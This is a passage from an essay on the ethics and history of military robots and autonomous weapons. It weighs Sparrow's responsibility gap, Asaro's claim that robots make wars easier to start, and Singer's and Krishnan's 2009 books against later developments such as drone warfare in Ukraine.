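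Sparrow describes a region with fuzzy edges between tools and full moral agents. A tool can cause a death but has no ends of its own, so any responsibility belongs to whoever used it. Full moral agents answer for themselves. In the region between, commanders can no longer answer for what the agents do, and neither can the agents. Sparrow finds it easy to imagine robots becoming more than tools, but difficult to imagine them becoming full moral agents.

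Sparrow's conclusion is more qualified than his abstract, which says that the condition of responsibility "cannot be met". At the end of the paper he allows that an army could simply decide to hold the commanding officer responsible, so there would be somebody to put on trial. Deploying the weapon would then be unfair to the officer, who might be punished for something he did not control. If the army held nobody responsible, deploying it would be unfair to the people it might kill.

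Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, replied that whoever arms a child is plainly responsible for the killings that follow, and that armies may use robots that are reliable enough and spread the risks of war fairly. The first claim is right, but on its own it does not make robots acceptable. The adult is to blame because it is reckless to give a rifle to someone who cannot be trusted with it. If robots cannot be trusted either, the officer is responsible because he should not have deployed them, which is close to what Sparrow wanted to show. The defence of robots therefore depends on whether they spread the risks fairly and on evidence of how reliable they are.

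### Why human approval might not last

An army could avoid the dilemma by having a person approve every attack. Sparrow agreed that this would work in the short to medium term, but he expected the speed of combat and competition between armies to end the practice. The link to the operator was a particular weakness because an enemy would probably attack it early and, if successful, might disable all of an army's robots at once.

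The other early authors gave him some support. In *The Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), Jason Borenstein described gradually handing over more of the decisions as "the next logical step". Lin and colleagues observed that making soldiers watch every robot would limit its usefulness, because an army might want robots for their speed. They understood the laws of war generally to require human "eyes on target", but suggested that a well-tested program for identifying targets might count as a proxy for the eyes of the engineers who wrote it. An army that accepted this argument could formally keep the requirement without having a person check the target.

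Sparrow also thought that a pilot's approval might not settle who is responsible, because the software informing the decision may be wrong or "perhaps even 'deliberately' misleading". He found missile defence especially disturbing because a person might still press the button for a counter-strike, but would depend on an artificial intelligence to sort real warheads from dummies.

This extension of the argument is weaker than the prediction. Pilots have long relied on radar, maps and informants that could mislead them. If a pilot checks what he can and the information is still wrong, people usually blame whoever carelessly supplied it, or call the death an accident. Software raises a new problem only if it belongs in Sparrow's middle region, and a program that labels aircraft as friend or foe does not.

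### Whether any weapon was in the middle region

The same objection applies to the argument as a whole. None of the weapons Sparrow surveyed had ends of its own. Even LOCAAS, the munition that would search for its own targets, would serve its users' purposes. The Future Combat Systems project was much more ambitious, but nothing in his account of it suggests that the Army wanted robots that would form their own values.

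Sparrow wrote that he wanted "to remain agnostic" about how far existing or future weapons were truly autonomous, and that current machines were well below the level of autonomy his argument concerns. He took the predictions of others seriously to see what followed from them. His argument is conditional, so it does not depend on such weapons already existing. If armies build weapons that choose their own ends but cannot suffer punishment, they will have nobody whom they can fairly hold responsible for the war crimes those weapons commit.

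In his last sentence, however, he concludes without any condition that for the foreseeable future the use of weapons controlled by artificial intelligence "is therefore unfair". To reach that conclusion he needs a reason to believe that such weapons will be in the middle region, which he cannot have while remaining agnostic. He relied largely on writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, who expected machines to match or exceed human abilities within the century. Even if they were right, an army might not want a weapon with its own ends. Lin and colleagues thought that armies should avoid such a weapon "at all costs".

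Later critics have emphasized this point. A post on Practical Ethics, based on a 2017 article in the journal that published Sparrow's paper, concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that artificial intelligence continues a long trend in which weapons, from artillery to strategic bombing, have increasingly distanced those who use force from those who suffer it. It argues that the technology speeds up this trend but "does not fundamentally alter the moral structure" of war.

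These critics are probably right about the weapons armies have now. Even if the Russian drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia chose its final target by itself, it had no purposes apart from those of the people who launched it, and it is fair to blame them. A weapon like this fits Matthias's argument better than Sparrow's, because software with no purposes of its own can still learn to recognise targets in ways its makers cannot fully inspect.

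Matthias's responsibility gap is also easier to close. If an officer knows how often a weapon attacks the wrong people, it is fair to hold that officer responsible for deciding that the risk was worth taking. If nobody has measured the error rate, we can hold the officials who deployed the weapon responsible for using it without that information.

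## Whether robots would make wars easier to start

Military robots might do harm by making wars more common, even if an army could name someone responsible for every killing. Peter Asaro raised this worry in "How Just Could a Robot War Be?" (2008), and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control repeated it in its 2009 mission statement. *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2022) quotes Asaro's fear that robotic soldiers "will make it easier for leaders to take an unwilling nation into war".

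Asaro was thinking mainly of democracies. Leaders who want an unpopular war have to persuade voters that it is worth the cost, and a central part of that cost is the number of their own soldiers who will die. According to Asaro, governments have responded by choosing relatively safe ways of fighting and by investing in technology that protects their troops and makes them more lethal. Robots would continue this trend. Put as premises, the argument is:

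1. Deaths among a country's own soldiers are a large part of what a war costs its leaders politically.
2. Robots would reduce these deaths.
3. Leaders who pay less for war will choose it more often.
4. Some of the additional wars will be unjust.
5. Therefore robots would lead to unjust wars that would not otherwise have happened.

The third premise describes what economists call moral hazard, in which people take more risks when others bear the consequences. Here, those others are mostly foreigners, who cannot vote the leaders out. Small Wars Journal's *RPA Ethics* treats moral hazard as one of three ethical issues specific to remotely piloted aircraft.

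The first premise is plausible but does not hold for every war. FPRI's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* (2019) argues that the American public reacts badly to battlefield casualties unless it believes national survival is at stake. If so, robots would mainly add wars of choice, since leaders would fight wars of survival anyway.

Wars of choice can also be just. The deaths of 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu in October 1993 were one reason the US government stayed out of Rwanda during the genocide the next year. Simpson (2015), in *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry*, cites Beauchamp and Savulescu, who argue in defense of drones that states will be more willing to carry out humanitarian interventions if their own troops are safe. This doesn't refute Asaro's fourth premise, which requires only that some of the extra wars be unjust. But a case against robots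 would also require showing that the unjust wars would do more harm than the humanitarian interventions would do good.

### Kahn's paradox of riskless warfare

Asaro's worry comes partly from *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare*, an essay by the legal scholar Paul Kahn (2002). Kahn started from the traditional view that soldiers may kill one another in war because each side endangers the other. Every state tries to protect its soldiers, but if a powerful state succeeds completely, the enemy's soldiers no longer threaten its own, and the usual justification for killing them disappears. Kahn concluded that such warfare must become policing, with different rules of engagement and different institutions to control the decision to use force.

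The change would be large. As Simpson explains, soldiers at war may bomb an enemy outpost even if its occupants are not about to attack anyone. Police may kill only to stop an imminent threat to life, and must otherwise arrest suspects so that they can be tried.

Simpson has some sympathy for Kahn but finds a flaw in the move to policing. Suppose a weak state is massing troops near a powerful state's border for an unjust attack. If the powerful state may only police them, it must either wait for the attack or send people in to make arrests. Sending people in would endanger them, although their safety was the whole reason for treating the conflict as police work. Simpson thinks physically enhanced soldiers might solve this problem, because they could make arrests without much risk. A robot that could make arrests would solve it too, but the armed drones of Kahn's time could only watch or kill.

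Kahn's paradox is mainly about who may be killed, while Asaro's argument is about how often leaders will go to war, so one could accept either without the other. They overlap in Kahn's point about institutions, because a government that risks none of its soldiers has less need to ask the public's permission. Jai Galliott connects the two more directly. According to Simpson, he argues that a state with an enormous technological advantage can usually respond to aggression without full-scale combat, so its wars are seldom a last resort.

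### Whether weapons affect the justice of a war

Lin and colleagues gave several replies to Asaro in their Navy study. They first argued that robots make no difference to whether a war is in self-defence, is a last resort or does more good than evil. A war that fails these conditions is unjust whatever weapons the army uses.

This reply addresses a claim about what justifies war, but Asaro was predicting what leaders will do. Cheap guns may lead to more murders even though they don't change what counts as murder. Blanchard and Taddeo reply to Asaro in a similar way when they write that leaders, not weapons, are at fault for a breach of the principle of last resort. They are right about whom to blame, but they also acknowledge that whether leaders will respect the principle is an empirical question, and that is the question Asaro raised.

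The reply is also partly wrong, because robots can change whether a war is just. Proportionality in *jus ad bellum* compares the good a war will do with the harm it will cause, including the deaths of a state's own soldiers. If robots prevent those deaths, a war that would have been disproportionate may become proportionate. Robots might also give a weak state a reasonable chance of success that it previously lacked.

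Blanchard and Taddeo object that nobody can do this calculation reliably, especially across a series of future wars. They draw on Michael Walzer's argument that there is no general rule about whether less restrained fighting makes wars shorter. They add that new weapons change what war is, so counting wars before and after robots does not compare like with like. These are good reasons to distrust precise forecasts, but governments often buy weapons based on rough ones, and a rough forecast that leaders will use force more often should count too.

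Roff, in *Lethal autonomous weapons and jus ad bellum proportionality*, takes the opposite view from the Navy study. She argues that proportionality would prohibit even a clearly defensive war against an unjust aggressor if the defender planned to fight it with autonomous weapons. Her claim is much stronger than any Asaro needs for his argument. It is also hard to accept when the defender is a small country with no other effective defence.

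### Armour, medicine and the number of wars

Lin and colleagues' better reply is that Asaro's argument also applies to body armour, long-range missiles and battlefield medicine, which reduce a state's casualties too. If it is wrong to make war safer for one's own side, they argue, armies should give up all of these and perhaps go back to bayonets, which is absurd. They nonetheless found "something sensible" in the idea that war must be terrible enough to deter leaders from starting it.

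The comparison does refute the view that whatever makes war easier is wrong for that reason alone, but Asaro need not hold that view. He can count easier wars as one harm of a technology and weigh it against the lives saved, in which case it matters how much easier war becomes. A better tourniquet only reduces the number of soldiers' deaths a president has to explain, while an army of robots might eliminate them.

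If robots made wars more frequent, the extra wars could kill more people than the robots saved. Suppose each war kills *s* of a state's own soldiers and *d* other people, and that robots reduce *s* to zero without changing *d*. Total deaths then rise if the number of wars grows by more than the fraction *s*/*d*. If a typical war kills 1,000 of the state's soldiers and 5,000 other people, 20 per cent more wars would cancel out the lives saved. If it kills only 100 of the state's soldiers and 5,000 others, 2 per cent more wars would be enough.

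This calculation leaves out whether the wars are just, and it assumes that robots kill as many other people as soldiers would. If Arkin is right that robots could kill fewer civilians, *d* would fall as well, and the state could fight more wars before the total rose. Still, the calculation suggests that the case for robots is weakest in lopsided wars, where a strong state has few of its own soldiers' lives to save.

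### Deterrence

Finally, Lin and colleagues replied that a state might prevent wars by building a force so powerful that nobody would dare fight it. They conceded that this could be unrealistic or start an arms race, but thought the approach had worked reasonably well with nuclear weapons.

Asaro worries that leaders who own a powerful robot army would be more willing to start wars. The army might well deter attacks on them, but it would not deter them from attacking others. Nuclear weapons discourage war because both sides expect it to be catastrophic, whereas robots are supposed to let at least one side fight with few losses.

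Lin and colleagues also drew a different lesson from nuclear weapons, that a "risk-free war" is probably a dream and any lowering of the barriers to war may be temporary. That could be true if rivals soon acquire similar robots. An enemy without robots might instead attack civilians in the robot-owning country. Asaro (2010), in *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, worried that soldiers who fight from computer terminals far from the battlefield lend credence to terrorists' claims that civilians are legitimate targets. But these consequences can restrain leaders only if they foresee them, and governments have often begun wars expecting them to be short, with few losses.

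### Strawser's duty to use drones

Asaro's argument is uncomfortable because it seems to treat soldiers' deaths as a useful way to restrain politicians. A soldier could reasonably object to dying for that purpose. In "Moral Predators" (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser defended a principle that supports this objection, that it is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk unless a good end requires it. On this principle, a commander has a duty to send a drone if it can carry out the mission as well as a piloted aircraft.

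*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) explains that the duty holds only if the war is just. In an unjust war, the commander should send neither the drone nor the pilot. The drone must also work as well as the pilot would, so the duty lapses if it is worse at telling civilians from combatants. Strawser saw nothing fundamentally new in drones, which he regarded as another step in "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe", according to *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014).

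Strawser's principle gives little support to autonomous weapons. A Predator's operator in Nevada is already safe, so letting the aircraft choose its own targets would not make him safer. Strawser opposed autonomous drones and told UConn Today, in *Zeroing in on Drones*, that a morally responsible human has to be involved. One could still extend his principle to autonomous weapons in places where the operator must stay near the fighting or where the enemy can jam the radio link.

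Critics have raised several objections to the duty. Anyone who accepts Kahn's paradox will reply that a perfectly safe pilot loses his permission to kill. According to Hall, Galliott argues, in the tradition of Walzer, that drone warfare violates proportionality. Another objection is that protecting soldiers can move the danger to civilians. Blanchard and Taddeo cite Walzer's criticism that NATO put too much of the risk on civilians in the 1999 Kosovo campaign by bombing from high altitude to protect its crews. Strawser's own conditions already account for this last objection, because a method that kills more civilians does not work as well.

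Strawser and Asaro can also both be right, since Strawser takes the war as given and Asaro asks which wars will happen. A doctor should treat a skier's broken leg properly even if good treatment makes people ski more recklessly, but the resort may close a dangerous slope. Similarly, a commander might have a duty to use the drones he has, while a legislature has good reason to limit when the government may use them, or states have good reason to limit by treaty which ones they may own.

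### Pakistan and Libya

The argument does not depend on autonomy, so the record of remotely piloted drones is evidence for or against it. Asaro pointed to American drone strikes in Pakistan, with which the United States was not at war. He argued that without drones, the United States could have kept a lethal presence there only by getting Pakistan's open consent, extending the Afghan war zone, committing an act of war, or risking the lives of pilots and commandos in raids. He compared this to online casinos, which use physical distance to get around gambling laws.

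The comparison with commandos is slightly weaker than Asaro suggests, because American commandos did enter Pakistan in May 2011 to kill Osama bin Laden. But such raids were rare, while drones carried out hundreds of strikes. Asaro conceded that conventional air strikes and commando raids had killed far more civilians in Afghanistan than drones had, but replied that one should also ask whether the raids were a good strategy at all. If nobody would have ordered a raid, the alternative to a drone strike is doing nothing, and the strike may be worse than that even if it is better than a raid.

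Walzer later made a similar argument in an essay summarised in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Ethics, Technology & War*. He argued that governments are tempted to use drones more, and to relax the rules for using them, because drones carry little military or political risk. He thought the Obama administration had relaxed its restrictions on targeted killing without public debate.

Peter Singer made the best-known case that robots would make wars easier to start, basing it on a single campaign, the American intervention in Libya. In *Robots at War*, an excerpt from his book *Wired for War*, Singer (2009) wrote that robots raised "troubling new questions about how and when we wage war". In a January 2012 *New York Times* essay, "Do Drones Undermine Democracy?", he argued that some of the answers could be found in the Libyan intervention.

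Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must generally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. American forces began attacking Libya on 19 March 2011 and were still fighting when the 60 days ended. In June the administration told Congress that it did not need approval, because the operation no longer amounted to "hostilities" under the law. It gave several reasons, including that there were no American ground troops, no sustained exchanges of fire and no serious threat of American casualties. Singer argued that drones, which carried out 146 strikes in Libya from late April, had been critical to avoiding a vote.

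Libya is good evidence for part of Asaro's argument. The safety of American forces made it easier to win support for the war, and the government also used it as a legal reason for not asking Congress to authorise the operation. On 24 June the House of Representatives refused to authorise the operation but also rejected a bill to restrict its funding.

Libya is weaker evidence about robots. The campaign began with cruise missiles and piloted aircraft a month before the first armed drone missions, and piloted aircraft flew throughout. NATO had also fought over Kosovo with crewed bombers and lost no one in combat. A government can often keep its own casualties low by bombing from high altitude, if the enemy's air defences are weak enough. Drones probably made the Libyan operation easier to continue, but it would likely have started without them.

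The UN Security Council had authorised the use of force in Libya to protect civilians, and Strawser cited the intervention as a humanitarian use of drones, so Libya does not show that the extra wars are unjust either.

### What experiments can add

Survey experiments can show how the choice of weapon affects public support for the use of force, which a single campaign cannot. Researchers describe the same mission to everyone but randomly vary the weapon. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke used this method in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), a study for the US Army War College, and found more support for using force when the attack involved drones than when it involved ground troops.

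This supports Asaro's claim that voters care about the risk to their own soldiers. To test what drones add, it is more important to compare them with piloted aircraft, which also keep infantry out of danger and were the realistic alternative in Libya. Opinions about a hypothetical mission are also only one influence on a real decision. A president may ignore public opinion, or may prefer drones for military reasons.

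Later research on escalation complicates the argument. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and players retaliated less for the drone. Similarly, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But Iran may have been more willing to fire because nobody was on board. Drones could therefore lead to more small attacks while making each one less likely to grow into a war.

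## Wired for War, Killer Robots and the claim of a revolution in warfare

Asaro asked whether robots would make wars more frequent, while two books published in 2009 argued that robots would change war itself. Peter Singer's *Wired for War* compared their arrival to the start of the Atomic Age, and Armin Krishnan's *Killer Robots* has a chapter called "The Robotics Revolution of Warfare". "Revolution" has a fairly specific meaning in the study of war, so we can check whether the books' evidence supports the claim.

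### What counts as a revolution

The historian Michael Roberts introduced the idea of a revolution in warfare in a 1955 lecture on European armies between 1560 and 1660. It reached American defence planning partly through the Soviet Union. According to the foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), first issued in 1992, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment noticed in the 1970s that Soviet officers seemed to think a period of major change in warfare had begun.

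Krepinevich (1994), in *Cavalry to Computer*, gave a standard set of criteria for a military revolution. It needs new technology, military systems that use it, new ways of operating, and organisations that have adapted to these changes. All four are necessary, and together they must fundamentally change how wars are fought and make armed forces far more effective, often by a factor of ten or more.

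Krepinevich counted as many as ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century. In the earliest, English archers with six-foot yew longbows learned to defeat armoured cavalry. Their success depended on both the bow and the tactic of combining archers with dismounted men-at-arms. Archers were also much cheaper to equip and train. Cannon took longer to have a comparable effect. They became common on European battlefields about sixty years after Roger Bacon wrote down a recipe for gunpowder in 1267, but almost another century passed before they regularly forced besieged cities to surrender.

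Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* objected that "revolution" implies a suddenness that gradual military change lacks. Krepinevich's answer was that the shift from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships took about half a century, but that armies and navies recognise fairly quickly that the old ways no longer work. This makes a revolution hard to identify while it is happening, but one can still check which of the four elements are present.

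### Singer's interviews and figures

For *Wired for War*, Singer interviewed people who built robots, used them, worried about the law or fought on the other side. His interviewees included 19-year-old drone pilots, four-star generals, science fiction writers, Iraqi insurgents, and staff of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. In a Carnegie Council talk of the same title, Singer (2009) recalled that no foundation wanted anything to do with the project.

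His most striking evidence was the growth in the number of robots. In *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, an essay adapted from the book, Singer (2009) reports that US forces invaded Iraq in 2003 with no robots on the ground. They had 150 by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. By then the US military also owned 5,331 drones, almost twice its number of crewed fighter planes. These figures are rough. Sharkey gave a range of 6,000 to 12,000 for ground robots, but even 6,000 would be forty times the 2004 figure.

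The totals are less impressive as evidence of robots that fight. A Raven, a four-pound drone that a soldier throws into the air, counts the same as a Global Hawk, which cost $35 million without its support system. Most of the ground robots looked for bombs. The first to kill anyone seems to have been the MARCBOT, a $5,000 machine that looked like a toy truck. One unit attached Claymore mines to its MARCBOTs and drove them into alleys where the soldiers thought insurgents were hiding, and each attack destroyed the robot.

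### Who fights, and who decides

Singer's main thesis was that robots change who fights as well as how. He argued that earlier revolutions gave armies weapons that went farther, fired faster or made bigger explosions. Robots do this too, but they also end what he called humanity's "5,000-year-old monopoly" on fighting wars.

The longbow also changed who fought, as common infantrymen took over from knights, so the contrast with earlier revolutions is too sharp. The new element in Singer's account is a fighter that is not a person, and in 2009 this was mostly a prediction. People still fired the weapons on Predators and SWORDS robots, though their experience of war had changed. Singer called them "cubicle warriors" and quoted a Predator pilot who shot at targets for 12 hours, drove home, and was soon at the dinner table talking to his child about homework.

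Singer thought that machines were nonetheless taking over the decisions. His *In the Loop?* (2009) traces this to the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which calculated when a bomber should drop its bombs. The Aegis system, which has defended US warships since the 1980s, has four modes. In the most restricted one, people work with the computer to judge what to shoot and when. In "casualty" mode, the computer does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit. The crew can override the computer in every mode, but Singer argued that in practice this power is often only a veto, which people are reluctant to use.

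Singer's main example was the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system was in its most restricted mode. By Singer's account, Aegis displayed the airliner as a fighter, and none of the 18 members of the command crew was willing to challenge the computer. Arkin had attributed the disaster partly to the crew's reasoning under stress. The Navy's inquiry supports Arkin more than Singer, because it found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew had misread its data. Singer's other example, from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, is better. Patriot missile batteries mistook two allied aircraft for enemy rockets, and the batteries' crews had only seconds to intervene.

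Like Sparrow, Singer expected the speed of combat and the risk of jamming to push people out of the loop. He also cited the cost of operators. The Army wanted two soldiers to supervise ten ground robots, but researchers had found that performance fell by an average of 50 per cent when an operator controlled two drones instead of one. An army that wants to save on personnel therefore has a reason to let each robot do more by itself.

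Singer thought exceptions to human control would accumulate. If a robot may act alone when the enemy cuts its radio link, it is easier to let it shoot back at a sniper, and then to let it shoot first. But an army can accept one exception and refuse the next. C-RAM, the land version of the Phalanx, already fired without a human command, but using it does not commit anyone to letting a machine shoot at people. Singer's evidence of what officials wanted is more persuasive than his slippery-slope argument. In 2007, for example, the Army asked for proposals for a system capable of "fully autonomous engagement without human intervention".

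### What Singer asked of the law

Singer wrote that governments should either ban armed autonomous robots soon or start working out how the law applies to them. If they kept the robots, he wanted a human to authorise any use of lethal weapons, so that a robot acting alone could use only non-lethal ones. He wanted limits on a robot's "self-defence", because the Pentagon had already argued that a drone may fire first at a radar that is tracking it. He also wanted the people who make and use robots to be accountable for them, with clear records of who designed, built, owned and commanded each one.

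The rule about lethal weapons is close to a ban. Taken literally, it would even stop the Phalanx from firing by itself at a missile, which Singer probably did not intend. His view of accountability is too harsh in that he would criminally prosecute a programmer who gets a village blown up "by mistake". It would normally be unjust to convict someone of a serious crime without showing that they were at least reckless or grossly negligent.

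He also thought that people discussing robot ethics paid too much attention to the machines and too little to the people who decide which robots to build and who may use them. He noted that the Los Angeles police were buying a drone to watch a high-crime area, which made sense as policing but raised questions about rights.

### How reviewers received *Wired for War*

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, writing in American Scientist (2009), thought Singer hyped the technology for the first 180 pages and then asked farsighted questions that too few others were asking. His main complaint was that Singer had not talked to enough critics outside the military and the robotics industry. For instance, Singer praised the Predator's ability to watch the back of a building for a "bad guy" escaping during a raid. Gusterson asked how an operator thousands of miles away could tell such a person from a civilian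 frightened of American troops.

Other reviews of *Wired for War* were kinder. The Cato Institute's review called the book "a tour de force". Rosenblatt thought it was largely a tribute to science fiction writers, and pitied the librarian who had to decide whether to shelve it under war, ethics or science fiction.

Singer relied heavily on anecdotes, and some were wrong. In a February 2009 talk at the Carnegie Council, he blamed a "software glitch" for the South African cannon accident, a year after the official inquiry had found a mechanical fault.

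### Krishnan's survey and his proposals

Krishnan's book is closer to a textbook and covers the history of military robots, artificial intelligence, the conduct of war, law, ethics and arms control. According to a review in the *Central European Journal of International and Security Studies*, he starts from modern societies' unwillingness to lose soldiers. Robots need no salaries and feel no pain or fear, so armies can use them to fight with fewer people and perhaps at lower cost. The review describes a clash in the US Army between traditionalists, who do not want machines to make decisions, and revolutionaries. Krishnan expected the traditionalists to lose because of pressure from society.

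Krishnan, in *Killer Robots: Legality and Ethicality of Autonomous Weapons*, expected humans to leave the battlefield first and perhaps later to stop making most of the decisions. His publisher's summary names law and ethics, not technology, as the likely main obstacles. He discussed robots taking people's jobs, rights for robots, wars fought with microscopic machines, and swarms that turn against their makers. He wanted international law to cover autonomous weapons, and he wanted some form of supervision over the technology. But he thought that limited use of these weapons could make war less deadly and, in some circumstances, even bring world peace. The journal's reviewer saw this uncertainty as the core of the book.

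Krishnan was more definite in a 2013 essay for E-International Relations. He accepted autonomous weapons in defensive roles, where they fire at a narrow set of targets in places with few civilians, such as the high seas. He wanted international limits on offensive weapons that search for targets where civilians live, and on any use of autonomous weapons outside war zones, including by police.

His main reason was that governments might deliberately misuse the weapons. A government that is losing a war could remove the ethical safeguards from its robots. A criminal government could use robots against its own people, and the robots would lack the reluctance to kill that holds back most soldiers. Krishnan feared that genocide could then be faster and larger than ever before. This argument is serious, but it also raises a problem for his proposal, since signing a treaty will not stop a government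 that is willing to commit genocide. A treaty would help mainly by making such weapons harder to buy.

Singer and Krishnan therefore worried about different things. Singer expected people to lose control gradually through a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable. Krishnan, by 2013, doubted that armies would want weapons unpredictable enough to question orders, and was more afraid of what people would do with obedient ones. Kanwar (2011) reviewed both books, along with Arkin's and a legal textbook, in *Post-human humanitarian law*. Kanwar's view was closer to Singer's, arguing that the problem for the laws of war is the gradual removal of humans, not the introduction of robots.

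Reviewers also praised Krishnan's book. *Choice* magazine "highly recommended" it, and the *Australian Defence Force Journal*'s reviewer thought it would serve researchers as a textbook and a starting point for their own work. The publisher selected both extracts, so they are weak evidence of what critics thought overall.

### Whether there was a revolution in 2009

Military robots clearly met Krepinevich's criteria for new technology and new systems. Singer's sources dated the turning point to 1995, when engineers combined drones with GPS, and the number of robots in Iraq shows that armies had moved well beyond prototypes.

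There was less evidence of new ways of operating. Predator operators did work in a new way, since they could watch a village from the air for days, learn the residents' routines and notice a truck that had not been there the day before. But most ground robots did an existing job more safely, such as inspecting a suspected bomb so that a soldier did not have to.

Armies had changed their organisation even less. Ordinary soldiers flew small Raven drones, and one of the best pilots was a cook, but having a few of these drones changed a brigade little. Brigades with more robots than crewed vehicles existed only in plans.

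Nobody could show a tenfold gain in effectiveness either. In CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Interview* (2009), Singer said that drones had reportedly killed 11 of the top 20 al-Qaeda figures the United States had "gotten". Gusterson cited an estimate by David Kilcullen, an adviser to General David Petraeus, that drones in Pakistan had killed 14 Taliban and 700 civilians. The two counts measure different things, and neither shows who was winning. Singer acknowledged that nobody had a good answer to whether precise strikes would create new enemies.

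Singer's comparison with the First World War suggests that the revolution had not yet happened. He said that the new machines of that war, such as the tank, were useful but did not change its fundamentals, and that the United States now had about as many ground robots as Britain had tanks in 1918. Krepinevich pointed out in *The National Interest* that most armies were not convinced of what Germany's blitzkrieg could do until the Second World War. If robots were like tanks, it was too early in 2009 to know whether they would revolutionize warfare.

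### Congress's goals and Future Combat Systems

In 2000, Congress set goals for one-third of deep-strike aircraft to be uninhabited by 2010 and one-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. According to Singer, Senator John Warner pushed for these goals mainly because politicians believed, after the 1991 Gulf War, that the public would no longer tolerate many casualties. Lin and colleagues wrote that these shares "must" be uninhabited, but the law set them as goals, which the military could legally miss.

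The military missed both goals by a wide margin. All the bombers in service in 2010 had crews. The Navy's X-47B, an experimental uncrewed jet designed to test carrier-based strike, first flew in 2011 and never entered service. Predators and Reapers could attack targets but were too slow and vulnerable to fly deep into defended territory. In 2015 the Army had no robot combat vehicles in regular service, although the goal was a third of its fleet.

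By 2012 almost one in three US military aircraft was a drone, but most of these drones were Ravens. The growth came in small aircraft that gave soldiers a view they had not had before, whereas Congress had expected robots to replace existing bombers.

Future Combat Systems was the Army's attempt to rebuild itself around robots and networks. In February 2009, Singer said the $230 billion programme would start delivering new equipment to units in 2011. The Army would be ready by 2015 to form the new brigades, each with 330 uninhabited vehicles, 300 crewed ones and more than a hundred drones.

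Two months later, Defence Secretary Robert Gates announced that he would cancel the programme's crewed vehicles because their design did not adequately reflect what the Army had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon ended the whole programme that June, after spending about $18 billion. The Army never formed the planned brigades. It tried to keep some of the smaller robots and sensors but had dropped most of them by 2011.

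### What armies use now

Both sides in the war in Ukraine use robots on the mass scale that Singer predicted, but with much cheaper machines. They fly small drones that cost a few hundred dollars each and explode on impact. Ukraine made roughly two million drones in 2024, and by 2025 drones were causing the majority of battlefield casualties, according to most estimates. Russia also launches long-range attack drones at cities, sometimes hundreds in a night. Ground robots mostly carry supplies, lay mines and evacuate the wounded, though some carry guns.

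Other armies have started to copy this. In July 2025 the US defence secretary ordered the services to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. The US Air Force was also flight-testing uninhabited jets to accompany crewed fighters. Krishnan wrote in 2013 that an F-22 could control up to 40 such drones, but in 2025 the Air Force was still working with prototypes.

All four of Krepinevich's elements are present in Ukraine. Troops disperse and hide because drones watch the front constantly, and in 2024 Ukraine made its drone units a separate branch of the armed forces. The case for calling this a revolution is therefore much stronger than it was in 2009. It is weaker if "revolution" has to mean a change in who fights, as it did for Singer, because people still pilot most of the drones.

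Fully autonomous attacks on people are harder to document. Brookings' *Applying arms control frameworks to autonomous weapons* dates what may have been the first to March 2020. United Nations investigators reported that a Turkish-made drone capable of autonomous attack was used in Libya, but they did not establish that it chose its own targets. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control* describes the mass adoption of autonomous weapons as inevitable, but this case and the AI-powered drones flying in Ukraine in 2026 are not enough to show this.

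### Errors of timing and errors of kind

Some forecasts of the time named a date, which makes them easier to check.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots equivalent to human infantry (average answers of US scientists and soldiers in a survey) | 2020 (scientists), 2025 (soldiers) | No army has them |
| Autonomous robots as the norm on the battlefield (US Joint Forces Command, 2005) | 2025 | Drones are the norm in Ukraine, but people pilot most of them |
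| Tens of thousands of robots in one conflict (Air Force general quoted by Singer) | No date | Far exceeded in Ukraine |
| Robots with human-level intelligence (scientists' view, as Krishnan reported it) | 2030 | Not yet due; software has advanced much faster than robots' bodies |
| Military robots with a billion times the computing power (Singer) | About 2034 | Does not follow from the growth rate he gave |

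Singer said that computing power doubles every two years and that robots would therefore be a billion times more powerful within 25 years. This is an arithmetic mistake. Doubling every two years for 25 years gives a factor of about 5,800, and a billionfold increase would take 60 years.

The Joint Forces Command was wrong mainly about timing, since software is taking over more of what drone pilots do. The goal for ground vehicles was also set too early, because driving across a battlefield is harder for a machine than flying over it. But the plans for bombers, robot brigades and robot infantry wrongly assumed that an army would replace each expensive weapon or soldier with an expensive robot that did the same job. Veruggio's roadmap had made the same assumption about humanoid soldiers. The machines that changed the war in Ukraine are more like the MARCBOT with a mine attached, which was cheap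 enough to lose in every attack.

Singer saw this possibility more clearly than the planners did. In the CNAS interview, he complained that Americans prefer big systems and estimated that the uninhabited jet on his book's cover would cost $60 million to $80 million. He asked whether large numbers of tiny, disposable machines might be better, and whether the United States might lose its lead, as earlier pioneers had. He also warned that anyone could build a drone much like the Raven for about $1,000, and that Hezbollah had already flown four drones against Israel. Islamic State was dropping grenades from small commercial drones by 2017.

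Singer's prediction about jamming was only partly right. Jamming in Ukraine encouraged engineers to write software that guides a drone over the last stretch after it loses its signal. But both armies also kept pilots in control by connecting drones to their operators with many kilometres of thin optical fibre. Singer had dismissed the cable-controlled ground robots of the 1980s because an enemy could disable them with a pair of scissors.

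## The International Committee for Robot Arms Control and the first calls for a ban

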